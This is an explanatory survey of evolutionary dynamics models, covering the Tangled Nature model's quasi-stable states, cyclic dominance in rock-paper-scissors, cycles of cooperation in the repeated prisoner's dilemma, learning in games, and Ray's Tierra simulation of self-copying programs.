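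In the second case, the mutant benefits from other types without helping them, like the parasite in a hypercycle. It does the same damage because in this model too, a type's growth depends on both its own numbers and those of its helpers. The mutant ends up without the types that helped it grow, and 277 is the population that a single type can sustain without help.

The rules don't favour mutants that are good for the population. In this example, any mutant that gives the residents some help can coexist with them, but the total population shrinks if that help is less than 0.25. At 0.05, N settles at about 563. The mutant still spreads, because its spread depends only on its own chance of reproducing.

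### The core and its cloud

With mutation switched on, a successful type must do better than replace its dead. An agent that reproduces disappears and leaves two copies, and each copy has a probability of (1 − u)ᴸ of matching it exactly. The type gains one agent if both copies match and loses one if neither does, so the average gain is 2(1 − u)ᴸ − 1. Births then balance deaths when

p = d / [2(1 − u)ᴸ − 1].

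For the standard run this gives p = 0.36 instead of 0.2. Hall and colleagues found a peak at this value during the quiet periods of their simulations.

They also found a second group of agents with almost no chance of reproducing. Their types differ slightly from a successful type and persist only because its faulty copies keep replenishing them. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020) calls the first group the core and the second the cloud. The core consists of types linked by mutual help, and the cloud consists of many types with few agents each, often mutants of core types. Because p must average 0.2 over the whole population, the cloud would make up about 44% of the agents if the core reproduced at 0.36 and the cloud not at all.

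Christensen and colleagues called such a state a quasi-evolutionarily stable strategy, or q-ESS. It resembles Maynard Smith's evolutionarily stable strategy in that the residents resist most newcomers, but it is only "quasi" stable because a mutation can still end the state.

A run reaches its first q-ESS quickly. In one run that Christensen and colleagues started with 500 identical agents, the original type soon died out, and its descendants reached a stable configuration within 110 generations, after 34 branchings of the family tree. The later q-ESSs in their runs lasted from a few generations to hundreds of thousands.

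A q-ESS is insensitive to some disturbances. When Hall and colleagues changed the death rate, the strength of the relations or the harshness of the environment (μ) by up to 50%, either permanently or for 100 generations, the total population changed but the same types usually stayed in place. The two-type example shows why this happens for μ. Raising μ by half cuts N from 992 to 661 but leaves μN unchanged, and because μN is the same for every type, it does not affect which type reproduces more successfully. Similar changes to the mutation rate, however, easily ended a q-ESS.

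### How a quiet period ends

A weak core falls to the first good mutant that appears next to it. The pair in the example would not last long, because a mutant can invade it by getting more than 0.25 on average from the two residents. If relations have the distribution that Jensen and a colleague used in a later study, about 4% of all types meet that condition, and 40 types differ from one of the residents by a single digit.

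A core lasts only if all its neighbouring types have failed. By a rough calculation, a core type with 500 agents in the standard run makes about 1,800 copies per generation. Any particular string one digit away appears about 18 times per generation, one two digits away appears every four or five generations, one three digits away about every 350, and one four digits away about every 28,000. Mutants of mutants shorten the longer waits somewhat. After a few thousand generations, the types that threaten the core are mostly distant ones that have never appeared, or nearer ones that failed earlier but might succeed if the numbers of agents shift.

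Christensen and colleagues followed one collapse through a series of snapshots, 5 to 10 generations apart. A mutant appeared that had negative relations with most of the core but got strong enough help from one core type to survive for a short time. Before it died out, it drastically reduced one core type, and two others that depended on that type began to decline. The weakened core allowed in two more mutants that would have failed before. They were also short-lived, but they produced mutants that differed further from the existing types. Soon the first core type was extinct and another was nearly so. The turnover continued until a group of types appeared that supported one another well enough to form a new core.

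The type that brings down a configuration need not belong to the next one. This differs from Jain and Krishna's core-shifts, in which the new core either displaces the old one or is already present and able to replace it. The damage spreads because each core type's balance between births and deaths depends on the population sizes of the others. *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (2024) distinguishes disturbances that rearrange the core from those that make it collapse completely. Some types survive from one q-ESS into the next.

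Between q-ESSs, the population is small and its composition changes constantly. Hall and colleagues found that relations among the types present in these hectic periods looked like a random sample from the whole table. During a q-ESS, the relations were slightly biased towards help.

### The quiet periods get longer

In Christensen and colleagues' runs, the average length of the q-ESSs kept rising, while that of the hectic periods soon levelled off.

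That rise is weaker evidence of a real change than it looks. Christensen and colleagues also found that the frequency of q-ESSs of length t falls roughly as t to the power −1.8. If lengths follow such a distribution, a running average tends to keep rising even when the system does not change, because very long q-ESSs are common enough that a longer run is more likely to include one. Hall and colleagues instead counted transitions in windows of 1,000 generations, averaged over 400 runs, and found that the count fell with time. The same effect could produce some of that fall, but it would reduce the count only by a factor of about 2.5 between generation 1,000 and generation 100,000.

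*Tempo and Mode of Evolution in the Tangled Nature Model* (Jones, Jensen and Sibani, 2010) reports a much steeper decline in the frequency of transitions. The researchers ran the model 1,500 times for a million generations each and recorded how much the population changed over short intervals. Small changes were equally common at every age of the run. The chance of a large jump, which they took to mark a transition, was inversely proportional to the run's age, so it fell by a factor of 100 between generations 1,000 and 100,000. At that rate of decline, as many transitions should occur between generations 1,000 and 2,000 as between generations 100,000 and 200,000. This pattern is expected if each transition has to break a record of some kind.

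Jones and colleagues also found that birth rates during the quiet periods fluctuated less in older systems. The decrease was small but statistically significant. They suggest that a temporary surge in births produces extra mutants, which raises the chance that one of them will upset the core. In terms of the ball in the dip, the kicks would get weaker rather than the dip getting deeper. They do not explain why the later configurations fluctuate less.

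### More agents, more types and more mutual help

The population and the number of types present also rise in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in the age of a run adds about the same amount. Agents in a late configuration are no better at reproducing than agents in an early one, because births still have to balance deaths. Hall and colleagues confirmed that the average reproduction probability stays constant throughout. Agents do get more help from one another over time, which allows more of them to share the same resources. In the small example in the first line of the table above, the mutant helps the residents, so the population grows from 992 to 1,109, and p settles back at 0.2 for every agent.

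Researchers have disagreed about where the extra help comes from. Hall and colleagues found that each type had relations with a growing number of others, but they detected no change in the strength of those relations over time. Anderson and Jensen, in *Network properties, species abundance and evolution in a model of evolutionary ecology*, found a significant change in the strengths but not in the number of connections. Later accounts support Anderson and Jensen at least in finding that relations become more helpful. Jensen (2004), in *Emergence of species and punctuated equilibrium in the Tangle Nature model*, states that the relations among the types present become skewed towards positive values as one q-ESS replaces another. *Directionality measures in evolutionary ecological networks* (2025) links the longer lives of later communities to networks that are more robust and typically more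 mutualistic.

The drift is slow because strongly cooperative groups are rare. If a quarter of relations are non-zero and half of those are harmful, a group of three types has a 45% chance of containing no harmful relation. For five types the chance is 7%, and for ten it is about six in a million. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) makes a similar calculation for groups that assemble from a fixed pool of species, and concludes that only a small fraction of the pool should survive. The relations in the surviving group strengthen only with the logarithm of the pool's size, and the total population grows with them, in agreement with Tangled Nature simulations. A population that produces new types over time in effect draws on a growing pool, which may be why it also grows logarithmically.

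How long these trends continue depends on the string length, L. With L = 10 there are only 1,024 types, and Jensen reports that the switching stops after about 100,000 generations, once the population has found a configuration that practically nothing can dislodge. The time this takes grows exponentially with L, and nobody has been able to run the model with L = 20 long enough to see it settle. The steady improvement therefore happens during a very long approach to a final state, and a researcher who used short strings could miss most of it.

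### Why the shape of the reproduction curve matters

In the basic model, a mutation is as likely to raise an agent's H as to lower it by the same amount. Jensen explains the long-run improvement by the shape of the curve that turns H into a probability p. The curve bends upwards below p = 0.5, which is where agents with a death rate of 0.2 are found. If an agent with p = 0.2 has two mutant offspring, one with H raised by 1 and the other with H lowered by 1, their values of p are 0.40 and 0.08. The gain of 0.20 is larger than the loss of 0.12, so the mutants' average is about 0.24, higher than their parent's p.

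Jensen cites simulations that tested this by replacing the curve with straight segments, so that equal steps up and down in H had equal effects on p. Successive q-ESSs no longer became more stable. This is good evidence that the curvature matters, but the explanation seems incomplete. Even on a straight line, a mutant that reproduces more than its neighbours should spread and one that reproduces less should vanish, so natural selection can work without the curvature. Jensen argues that the requirement is less special than it sounds, because any smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 must bend upwards somewhere.

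### Too much mutation

Above a mutation rate called the error threshold, no q-ESS forms and the whole run is one hectic period. In Eigen and Schuster's account, the same kind of limit kept early self-copying molecules short.

di Collobiano, Christensen and Jensen, in *The Tangled Nature model as an evolving quasi-species model*, derived the threshold from the balance between births and deaths. In a hectic period the average agent has p = d, which for d = 0.2 means H = −1.39. To become part of a core, a type must reach the higher p that makes up for its faulty copies. With the standard mutation rate this is 0.36, or H = −0.58. Some types must therefore get at least 0.81 above the average by chance. The higher the mutation rate, the larger this gap becomes, while the spread of H in a hectic period depends mainly on k. Writing the spread as αk and setting it equal to the gap gives the threshold

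u* = 1 − {[(1 − d)e^(−αk) + 1 + d] / 2}^(1/L).

A value of α = 0.07 fitted their simulations. With k = 14.3, this gives a spread of almost exactly 1 and a u* of about 0.0145, a little above the standard rate of 0.0125.

The change is sharp. In one series of runs, di Collobiano and colleagues raised the mutation rate from 0.009 to 0.0108 in small steps. The hectic periods between q-ESSs lengthened, and at 0.0108 no q-ESSs remained. With α = 0.07 and the relation strength they give, the formula would put the threshold at about 0.018, so it should not be taken too literally. These runs had a lower μ than those used for the fit, and di Collobiano and colleagues note that α depends on μ as well as on the relations. The formula explains why a threshold exists and how it varies, but finding the threshold's value still requires simulations.

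For long strings, the threshold is proportional to 1/L, so doubling the length halves the mutation rate a core can tolerate. Di Collobiano and colleagues point out that organisms with longer genomes do have lower mutation rates per unit of DNA.

### Influence of the whole on the part

Once a core exists, a newcomer's success depends on how it fits in with the types already there. This suggests that the community as a whole affects its members, as well as the other way round. Brinck and Jensen (2018), in *Bottom-up versus top-down control and the transfer of information*, tried to measure both directions with transfer entropy. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the amount by which knowing the present value of X improves a forecast of the next value of Y, compared with a forecast from the present value of Y alone:

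TE(X→Y) = Σ P(Y′, Y, X) ln [P(Y′ | Y, X) / P(Y′ | Y)].

Here Y′ is the next value of Y, P(Y′ | Y, X) is the probability of Y′ given the present values of Y and X, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. If X adds nothing to the forecast, the result is zero.

For each type, Brinck and Jensen treated the number of its agents as the part and the number of all other agents as the whole. They compared three settings, which they describe as early, medium and late stages of an ecosystem's development.

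| Stage | Mutation rate | From part to whole | From whole to part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.0115 | 0.0053 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.0052 | 0.0057 |
| Late | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0085 |

In the early setting, the parts are a better guide to the whole than the whole is to the parts, but the reverse is true in the late setting. Brinck and Jensen conclude that communities exert increasing selection pressure on their members as the communities develop.

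The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All the values are small, and the rise in the last column is modest compared with the variation between types. In the late setting the standard deviation is 0.0216, more than twice the mean, because a few types have very high values. By the usual standards, the stage had a large effect on the influence of parts on the whole but only a small effect on the influence of the whole on parts. Transfer entropy also does not show that one quantity causes another, because it measures only how well one forecasts the other.

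A bigger problem is that the stages are separate runs with different mutation rates, not different ages of one community. The strings had ten digits, so at a rate of 0.1 a copy has a 35% chance of being exact (0.9¹⁰). An agent that reproduces is replaced by two copies, of which 0.7 are exact on average, so no type can keep up its numbers, however much help it gets. The "early" community is beyond the error threshold and would never have matured. Brinck and Jensen's figures therefore show a difference between populations that can form a lasting core and one that can't. Testing whether the influence of the whole also grows from one q-ESS to the next would require measurements at different ages of a single run.

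## Strategies that displace one another in games

Tangled Nature assigns the relations between types at random. In a game, these relations follow from what the types do when they meet, so one can often predict which type will displace which. A game is a table of payoffs with an entry for each pair of strategies. Evolutionary game theory assumes that strategies with high payoffs spread because agents inherit them or copy them from successful agents.

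The usual way to write this is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and aᵢⱼ is the payoff to i against j, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), with fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Here fᵢ is the average payoff to strategy i in the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. Eigen and Schuster's equation for the hypercycle has this form, with the shared loss φ as the average. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so new strategies have to come from mutation.

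With two strategies, the equation allows few outcomes: one strategy displaces the other, the two coexist, or whichever starts above some threshold wins, as in the driving game. With three strategies, there may never be a winner.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, a pattern known as cyclic dominance. Suppose that a win earns b, a loss costs a and a tie is worth nothing. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors are r, p and s, their average payoffs are:

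- rock: bs − ap
- paper: br − as
- scissors: bp − ar

The shares stay put if all three are equal. To see what happens otherwise, follow the product rps, which is largest when the shares are equal and falls to zero when any strategy is missing. The replicator equation gives its proportional rate of growth as

(b − a) [1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)].

The square bracket is zero at equal shares and positive everywhere else, so the sign of b − a determines whether the product rises or falls. If wins and losses are equal, the product stays constant and the shares circle on a closed loop. If wins outweigh losses, the product rises and the shares spiral in to one third each. If losses outweigh wins, the product falls and the shares spiral outwards, bringing the population closer and closer to being all rock, then all paper, then all scissors. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives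 the general rule for games in which the three wins and the three losses differ in size. The outcome depends on the sign of the payoff table's determinant, which here is b³ − a³.

The outward spiral approaches a heteroclinic cycle, which *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) defines as a set of equilibria and the paths that connect them. Each equilibrium here is a population with only one strategy. None is an attractor. An all-rock population, for example, can resist scissors but not paper. The population lingers near all-rock only because paper is very rare when rock takes over.

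Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate this case with a = 1 and b = 0.55. When nearly everyone plays rock, paper grows at a rate of 0.55 and scissors shrink at a rate of 1. Suppose that rock has just taken over, leaving scissors at 1% and paper at 0.01%. Paper must grow a hundredfold to reach 1%, which takes about ln(100)/0.55, or 8 units of time. It then needs about 12 units to displace rock. But scissors, which come next, have been shrinking for most of that time, so they start from a much lower share than paper did. Carrying the calculation forward gives these stays:

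| Resident | Time with about 99% or more | Share of its successor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 8 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Paper | 22 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Scissors | 47 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Rock | 93 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Each takeover still lasts about 12 time units, while the ratio of each stay's length to that of the previous stay approaches a/b, or 1.82. In 1975, Robert May and Warren Leonard described the same lengthening cycle in a model of three competing species.

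Chance plays no part in these takeovers. The successor's share grows steadily throughout the quiet period, and anyone who could measure it while it is still tiny could calculate when the takeover will come. Someone who sees only the common strategies would see long quiet periods and quick changes, much like those of the ball in the dip.

As Hofbauer and Sigmund note, the time averages never converge, so rock has no long-run average share. Each stay is longer than the last, and by the end of its stay the current resident accounts for about 54% of the whole run, the previous one for 30% and the remaining one for 16%. These figures shift to the next strategy with each takeover.

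The stays can also keep getting longer only in an infinite population. A share of 5 × 10⁻²⁵ is less than one agent in any population that a computer could simulate. In practice scissors would die out, paper would displace rock, and the cycle would end. Even when wins equal losses, chance in a finite population pushes the shares outwards from their closed loops, according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). Mutation has the opposite effect because it replenishes rare strategies. If it kept every share at or above one in a million, no stay in the example could last longer than about 17 units. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) shows that with mutation the shares can settle into a cycle of fixed length.

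Adding strategies makes the order of takeovers harder to predict. In Rock-Paper-Scissors-Lizard-Spock, each of the five strategies beats two others and loses to two. *Stability of cycling behaviour near a heteroclinic network model of Rock-Paper-Scissors-Lizard-Spock* (Postlethwaite and Rucklidge, 2020) analyses the resulting network of linked cycles, in which either of two others can replace the resident strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that four strategies are enough to produce chaos in numerical simulations, where tiny differences in the starting point grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, even though the rule contains no randomness.

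### From defection to cooperation and back

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game about cooperation, also produces a cycle, though less obviously than rock-paper-scissors, whose rules define one. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so in a single round a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Most researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that players get more by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting.

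In the repeated game, another round follows each round with probability δ, which makes 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) explains. Three simple strategies are always defect (AllD), always cooperate (AllC) and tit for tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and ten rounds on average, the row strategy can expect these totals:

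| | Against AllC | Against TFT | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **AllD** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Among defectors, a defector earns 10 and a newcomer playing TFT earns 9, because it loses the first round. AllD therefore passes Maynard Smith's test. But TFT does very well against itself, so it would spread if there were enough of it. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* gives the share at which this starts. Write a and b for the payoffs to TFT against TFT and AllD, and c and d for the payoffs to AllD against the same two. The threshold is

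(d − b)/(a − b − c + d) = (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17,

or about 6%. In an infinite population, a single mutant never gets there. In a population of 100, it needs only about six agents, which luck can supply.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied always defect (AllD), tit-for-tat (TFT) and always cooperate (AllC) in finite populations with mutation. The population cycled from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD. AllD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that does better against itself than any alternative does, yet the long-run average population could consist entirely of TFT players.

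The table above shows how this can happen. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describe the standard procedure, called the Moran process. At each step, the computer picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Occasionally the copy mutates. With 100 agents and the payoffs above, one can calculate the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over:

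- TFT among AllD: about 4%
- AllC among TFT: exactly 1%, because both earn 30 and only luck decides
- AllD among AllC: about 41%

If mutations are rare and each mutant is equally likely to play either of the other two strategies, the population spends just under 80% of its time on tit-for-tat (TFT), 19% on always defect (AllD) and 2% on always cooperate (AllC). TFT lasts so long because no single mutant has more than a 1% chance of replacing it, whereas the second or third defector to appear takes over an AllC population.

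The result depends on population size, though. With 1,000 agents, TFT must spread by chance from one mutant to about 60 agents before it has the advantage. Chance has less effect in a larger population, so TFT's probability of taking over drops below 0.1%. The population then spends more time on AllD (about 57%) than on TFT.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* follows the same cycle in a population of 100 players who sometimes choose the wrong move. A TFT mutant takes over an AllD population with a probability of 0.013, only slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance. AllC then enters easily, because one mistake between two TFT players sets off a long exchange of retaliations, while AllC players keep cooperating after a mistake.

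García and Traulsen found that the way strategies mutate also affects which one is most common. They wrote each strategy as three digits, for the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is 001 and always-defect (AllD) is 111. When any of the eight possible strategies could mutate into any other, TFT was the most common over a wide range of settings. When only one digit could change at a time, AllD could no longer turn into TFT in one step, and TFT was the most common over a much narrower range.

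The number of newcomers that arrive together can also decide the outcome. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a 2026 study that draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, tested versions of TFT and two other strategies that remember two rounds. It reports that each of them took over a population of defectors in all 50 trials, but each trial began with 10 newcomers among 100 agents. In the example above, that many TFT players would already be past the threshold, so the trials do not show that a single mutant could invade.

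### Longer memories

In 1991, the physicist Kristian Lindgren ran a simulation in which the set of strategies could grow. Each strategy is a string of digits that gives a move for each possible recent history, with 0 for defect and 1 for cooperate. Players sometimes make mistakes. The population begins with the four strategies that remember only the opponent's last move. One of these is tit for tat (TFT), written 01 because it defects after a defection and cooperates after cooperation.

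Some mutations change a digit, while others double the string, so that 01 becomes 0101. The longer string also takes the player's own last move into account, but since both halves are the same, the player behaves as before and its payoff doesn't change. Later mutations can change only one half, which produces behaviour that no short string could. A memory of one move allows 4 strategies, two moves 16, three moves 256 and four moves 65,536.

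In Lindgren's runs, a few strategies made up most of the population for long stable periods, separated by rapid takeovers, often by strategies with longer memories. The game and its payoffs stayed the same throughout. As in Tangled Nature, each stable period lasted until a mutant arose that could invade.

The strategy 1001, which has a two-move memory, cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. The extra memory lets it recover from mistakes. If one of two 1001 players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating, whereas two TFT players would keep retaliating until another mistake stopped them. After defecting once by mistake against AllC, 1001 keeps defecting, so AllC can't spread among 1001 players without being exploited. 1001 is vulnerable to AllD, against which it cooperates every other round.

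In later versions of the simulation, Lindgren (1996) varied the noise, the payoffs and the way the program represents strategies. In one model, a very robust error-correcting strategy evolved. Spreading the population over space also helped cooperation. When the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, its only equilibrium is constant defection, but spatial populations usually avoided it.

Lindgren's takeovers depend on chance mutations, but irregular change can occur without them. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that a mixture of strategies that respond only to the previous round can produce chaotic swings in the level of cooperation.

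### How a harmless newcomer opens the door

AllD can't enter a population of TFT players directly, because it would earn 14 where they earn 30. It can enter after AllC has spread. If y is the share of AllC, a lone defector earns 14(1 − y) + 50y, which exceeds 30 once y is above 4/9, or about 44%. AllC earns the same as TFT, so it spreads only by chance, and in a population of 100 roughly one AllC mutant in 45 will reach that share. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. A neutral mutant, one that does exactly as well as the residents, spreads by chance and allows in a type that could not have entered before.

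Defectors can start to spread once AllC players make up more than 44% of the population. They grow by exploiting AllC players, and when those are gone, they face only the remaining TFT players. If more than about 6% of the population plays TFT at that point, the defectors decline again. A complete takeover therefore usually requires AllC to have displaced nearly all of the TFT players first.

If players make no mistakes, they all cooperate in every round while AllC replaces TFT, and every payoff stays at 30. The population steadily becomes easier to invade, but someone watching the moves could not detect this without testing how the players respond to a defection. In the Tangled Nature example, the danger came from the newcomer's own relations, but here it comes from a change in the residents.

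In García and van Veelen's simulations in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, such invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% with 1,000 agents. It makes sense that the proportion rises with population size, because a mutant at a disadvantage has almost no chance of taking over a large population, while a neutral one still has a chance of 1 in N, where N is the number of agents.

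If mutation can produce any strategy, apparently none is permanently safe from replacement. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) explored an infinite set of strategies for the repeated game in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that when strategies are unrestricted, none can resist every indirect invasion, so no evolutionarily stable strategy can exist. It does find stable mixtures in its own model, in which players take turns to move, but attributes their stability partly to the limited set of strategies. A stable outcome in a simulation may therefore persist only because the model excludes the mutant strategy that would have ended it. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) takes this possibility into account by including robustness against indirect invasions among its tests of stability.

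Indirect invasion also occurs outside the prisoner's dilemma. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (2024) considers people who contribute to a common good and also decide whom to help individually. If they refuse to help anyone who failed to contribute, but overlook a failure to help others, defectors can't invade directly. In the long run, though, defectors can invade through intermediate strategies that still contribute. Helpers can prevent this by judging people on both contributing and helping.

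### Players that learn

So far strategies have spread by reproduction or copying, but an individual who learns can behave much like a population. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with certain probabilities, and a move's probability rises when it does better than the player's average. These probabilities then follow a replicator equation, with the opponent's probabilities in place of the population's shares. The opponent learns in the same way, so each player's best move changes as the other learns.

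Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer applied this in 2002 to rock-paper-scissors between two players. In their version, one player gained something on every tie and the other lost the same amount, so the game stayed zero-sum. When ties were worth nothing, the players' probabilities of choosing each move changed in regular patterns. When ties had a value, some starting points led to chaos. Neither player ever settled on fixed probabilities. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain this mathematically by showing that in zero-sum games of this kind, a certain combination of the two players' probabilities never changes in value. The combination has a different value at the equilibrium, so the players can't approach it.

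That is one carefully chosen game. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such behaviour is typical, and turned to games with many possible moves. Their players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to human experiments. In one simple version, each move i has a score Qᵢ, and after each round

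new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the payoff that move i would earn against the opponent's current probabilities. The player then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The number α is the rate of forgetting. At α = 0.18, for example, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts for 14% of a new one. The number β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

If play settles, each score stops at πᵢ/α, and the player prefers move i to move j by a factor of

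e^((β/α)(πᵢ − πⱼ)).

The ratio β/α matters more than either number alone. When it is small, players spread their choices almost evenly whatever the payoffs, so the opponent has little to react to. When it is large, a small difference in payoffs causes a big change in behaviour, which changes the opponent's payoffs.

Galla and Farmer found that learning in complicated games fails to settle across a large range of settings. Play could become chaotic, involving so many independent quantities that the players' behaviour was effectively random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the work beyond two players and found that complex behaviour became more likely as players were added. This behaviour took the form of cycles or chaos in competitive games, while play in cooperative games could settle on many different outcomes, making it hard to know which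 one it would reach.

### Best-reply cycles

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoff table that would indicate whether players will settle. Suppose two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. Eventually they either reach a pair of moves that neither wants to change or repeat a cycle of moves. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so one player always wants to turn their coin over.

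When two players have two moves each, their best replies can be arranged in 16 ways, 2 of which form a loop. If the payoffs are random and independent, one game in eight therefore has a loop. With 30 moves each, 84% of games have at least one loop (36% have only loops and 48% have both loops and stopping points), and the other 16% have only stopping points. Loops are even more common when the players compete. With 10 moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no loops.

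Pangallo and colleagues roughly forecast how often play will fail to settle using the ratio C/(C + n), where C is the number of moves per player that belong to loops and n is the number of stopping points. For a game with one stopping point and one loop containing two moves per player, the ratio is 2/3. They tested the forecast by running six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, starting each game from 100 different points. One rule was a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which players repeat whatever has satisfied them. In another, players tried to anticipate the opponent's next move.

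The forecast correlated well with the results for all six rules, accounting for more than three quarters of the variation between groups of games with the same set of loops and stopping points. It is less reliable for individual games, since some without loops failed to settle and some with only loops settled on a mixture of moves. When play didn't settle, it seldom followed the loops and was usually chaotic. Under the rules without forgetting, however, one move dominated until another replaced it, and the time between replacements grew exponentially, as it does in rock-paper-scissors when losses outweigh wins.

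Random games may be a poor guide to real ones. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach with that of Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones. People design auctions and traffic rules, so the resulting games may also differ from random ones, although nobody has shown that they do.

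### When play does settle

Some kinds of game contain no best-reply loops. In coordination games, such as the driving game, players do best by matching each other. In potential games, a single quantity rises whenever any player makes an improving move, so a series of such moves can never return to where it started. Supermodular games, in which the benefit of doing more increases as others do more, also have no loops, and neither do games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out moves that are never worth making.

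Hofbauer and Sigmund collect several results about the replicator equation. A population close to an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it. If an evolutionarily stable mixture contains every available strategy, the population reaches it from any start in which all of them are present. If two players who meet always receive the same payoff, the average payoff never falls. In the driving game, when a share x of drivers keeps left, the average payoff is x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at an even split and highest when everyone keeps to the same side.

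These guarantees cover only the strategies in the payoff table, and they don't hold for every game. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that any reasonable adjustment process will, for some games, fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

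## Populations of self-copying programs

In some models of evolution, the agents are computer programs that share a memory. One program affects another by running its code, overwriting it or filling the space it needs. In Tangled Nature, the relations between types come from a random table, and in a game they come from the payoffs. With programs, nobody specifies the relations in advance, and usually the only way to discover them is to run the programs together.

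### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known system of this kind, a simulated computer called Tierra with room for 60,000 instructions (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He started each run with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which only copies itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, works out its length from them, reserves a memory block of that length and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program with its own simulated processor.

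When programs copy themselves, the computer flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips bits at random across the whole memory. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine that Ray calls the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors move up the queue. No program can write inside another program's block, but any program can read and run the code there.

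In Tierra, each jump instruction comes with a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of a numbered address, and the processor goes to the nearest complementary pattern, even if that lies inside another program. This allows a single mutation to produce a parasite. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor turns the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring have no copying routine, so when they call one, the processor finds a neighbour's routine and uses it to copy the parasite.

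The parasite does not directly harm its host, but competes with it for space. Ray (1996) notes in *parasites* that parasites copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy. If parasites become too common, many have no host within range, so their calls fail. The errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray did not design this negative feedback loop, which arose from a single flipped bit.

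More elaborate relations followed. The table lists the main types with their lengths in instructions, and the evidence that Ray gives for each.

| Type | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite (45) | Uses a neighbour's copying routine | In a trial, it and the ancestor coexisted indefinitely, in a stable cycle |
| Resistant host (79) | Defeats the first parasite | In a trial, the parasite soon died out |
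| New parasite (51) | Gets round the resistance | In a trial, it coexisted with the resistant host; 14 other parasites of the same length could not invade |
| Hyper-parasite (80) | Makes a parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite | Ray's reading of the code, and runs he describes |
| Social hyper-parasite (61) | Copies itself only next to similar programs | The same |
| Cheater (27) | Sits between social programs and captures their processors | The same |

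The ancestor measures itself once and stores the result. According to an account published by Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, resistant hosts discard it and measure themselves again before every copy. A parasite that runs their code loses the record of its own size and location. Repeated measuring takes the host extra time, and some parasites overcame the defence by measuring themselves repeatedly too.

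A hyper-parasite also measures itself again, but it keeps control of any processor that enters its copying routine. A parasite's processor that enters the routine ends up holding the hyper-parasite's location and length, and copies the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. Social types then evolved among them, and cheaters invaded the social types.

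The trials are good evidence about particular pairs of programs. The evidence for the order of the succession comes from runs that Ray describes, so it shows what can happen in Tierra but not how often. His evidence that parasites preserve diversity is also limited, because it comes from a single comparison. He started a community with hosts of 20 lengths and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, 8 lengths remained. When he repeated this with a parasite present, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own.

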